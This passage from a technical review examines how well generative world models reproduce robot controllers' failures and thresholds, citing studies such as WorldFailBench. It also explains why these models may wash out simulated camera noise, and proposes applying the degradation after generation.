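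Existing world models also make errors in absolute success rates. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two of them on eight controllers whose success rates in a conventional simulator range from 29 to 85 per cent. The paper's own model ranks all eight correctly and is off by 2.8 percentage points on average. The other model's estimates have a correlation of 0.91 with the simulator results, but they are 12 to 18 points too low for the three best controllers. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) likewise finds that world models tend to underestimate success before they are adapted to the specific robot. A world model can therefore underestimate a controller's overall success rate and still miss the conditions that make the controller fail.

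Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of error directly in *WorldFailBench*. They ran the same controllers in seven world models and in conventional simulators, and repeated part of the study with a real humanoid robot. They then compared the type of failure, when in the task it occurred, and the scene change that turned success into failure.

Zhang and colleagues distinguished planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. In the main simulator, the world models' estimates of how often each type occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. When the researchers repeated the simulator runs, the frequencies differed by 6 points.

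The world models predicted the stage of failure even less reliably. The best one had a correlation of 0.60 with the simulator for the controllers' success rates, but only 0.05 for how often they failed at each stage. Repeating the simulator runs gave correlations of 0.94 and 0.90, respectively. In one task, a robot had to arrange blocks by size. In the simulator, one controller failed while grasping the small block in 66 per cent of runs and while placing a block in 16 per cent. In one of the world models, the figures were 6 and 46 per cent, which would lead an engineer who relied on it to work on the wrong part of the task.

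To test thresholds, Zhang and colleagues searched the simulator for pairs of neighbouring conditions between which a controller's success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points. The conditions differed in an object's position, orientation or size. They selected 60 pairs, measured the success rates again with new random seeds, and ran each world model ten times under each condition. In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95 per cent), the world model underestimated the change. With one controller, for instance, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° cut the success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Two world models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement.

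The 95 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs of conditions between which the simulator's success rate changes most steeply, and ran the world models only at those conditions. A world model in which the bottle becomes too hard to grasp at −100° instead of −80° would show just as little change between the two conditions as one in which the angle never matters. Both models would be wrong for a tester, but a displaced threshold might be easier to correct. Running the world models across the whole range of angles would distinguish the two cases.

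### When the generator removes the noise under test

The WorldFailBench thresholds do not involve image quality. No 2026 study appears to have both degraded a world model's frames by measured amounts of blur, contrast loss or sensor noise and compared the resulting failures with those of a real robot whose camera was degraded in the same way.

Two studies come fairly close to testing a controller on degraded camera images in a generated world. *AdaReP* (2026) adds Gaussian noise or blur at set levels to the images a world model predicts. But the robot uses that world model to plan its own movements, so the test measures how well it copes with poor predictions rather than a poor camera. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the controller's current image, or raises its brightness by 0.10 or 0.20, without changing the simulated world. This is a sensible way to degrade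 the image, but the study simulates the world with a conventional simulator rather than a generative model.

Degrading only the starting frame of a world model may not work, because many of these models learn to ignore noise. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) adds a little noise to the earlier frames during training, so that small errors don't grow when the model later continues from its own imperfect predictions. This probably also teaches the model to remove sensor noise. If a tester starts with a noisy frame, the video could become clean within a few frames, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the controller copes well with noise.

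Dirt on the lens could disappear in a similar way. RoboWorld generates each frame using only the previous 77 frames, about five seconds of video, as context. In a 30-second run, the original dirty frame soon drops out of that context, and the smear remains only if the model keeps copying it into new frames.

The way researchers select world models can make this worse. The benchmark by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, includes an image-quality score that counts blur, overexposure and noise as defects. A model that faithfully reproduced a bad camera would lose points. (Their main finding is more helpful for testers: following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run matters more than realistic images.)

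Diffusion editing has the same problem. The refinement step adds strong noise to the frame and then removes it. The network cannot distinguish this added noise from the simulated sensor noise, so it will tend to remove both.

The remedy is to add the degradation last. With an edited simulator frame, the tester applies blur and sensor noise after the diffusion model has finished. With a world model, the controller receives the degraded frame, while the clean one goes back into the model's history:

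$$u_t=h\big(g_n(\hat c_t,\delta)\big),\qquad \hat c_{t+1}=M(\hat c_0,\dots,\hat c_t;\;u_0,\dots,u_t).$$

Here $\hat c_t$ is the world model's clean frame, and $g_n$ can be a formula or a small degradation model. The severity $\delta$ keeps its meaning, and the world model cannot smooth the noise away. The method suits camera faults better than fog, because simulating fog requires the distance to each object and most world models don't generate distances.

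The world model must predict correctly what happens when a controller with a degraded camera misses the cup or knocks it over. Zhang and colleagues adapted all their world models using expert demonstrations, which contain few such mistakes. This may be one reason the models reproduced failures so poorly. About half of the recordings in Ma and colleagues' benchmark come from controllers that sometimes failed. Training on such recordings would probably help, especially if some of the failures happened with a degraded camera.
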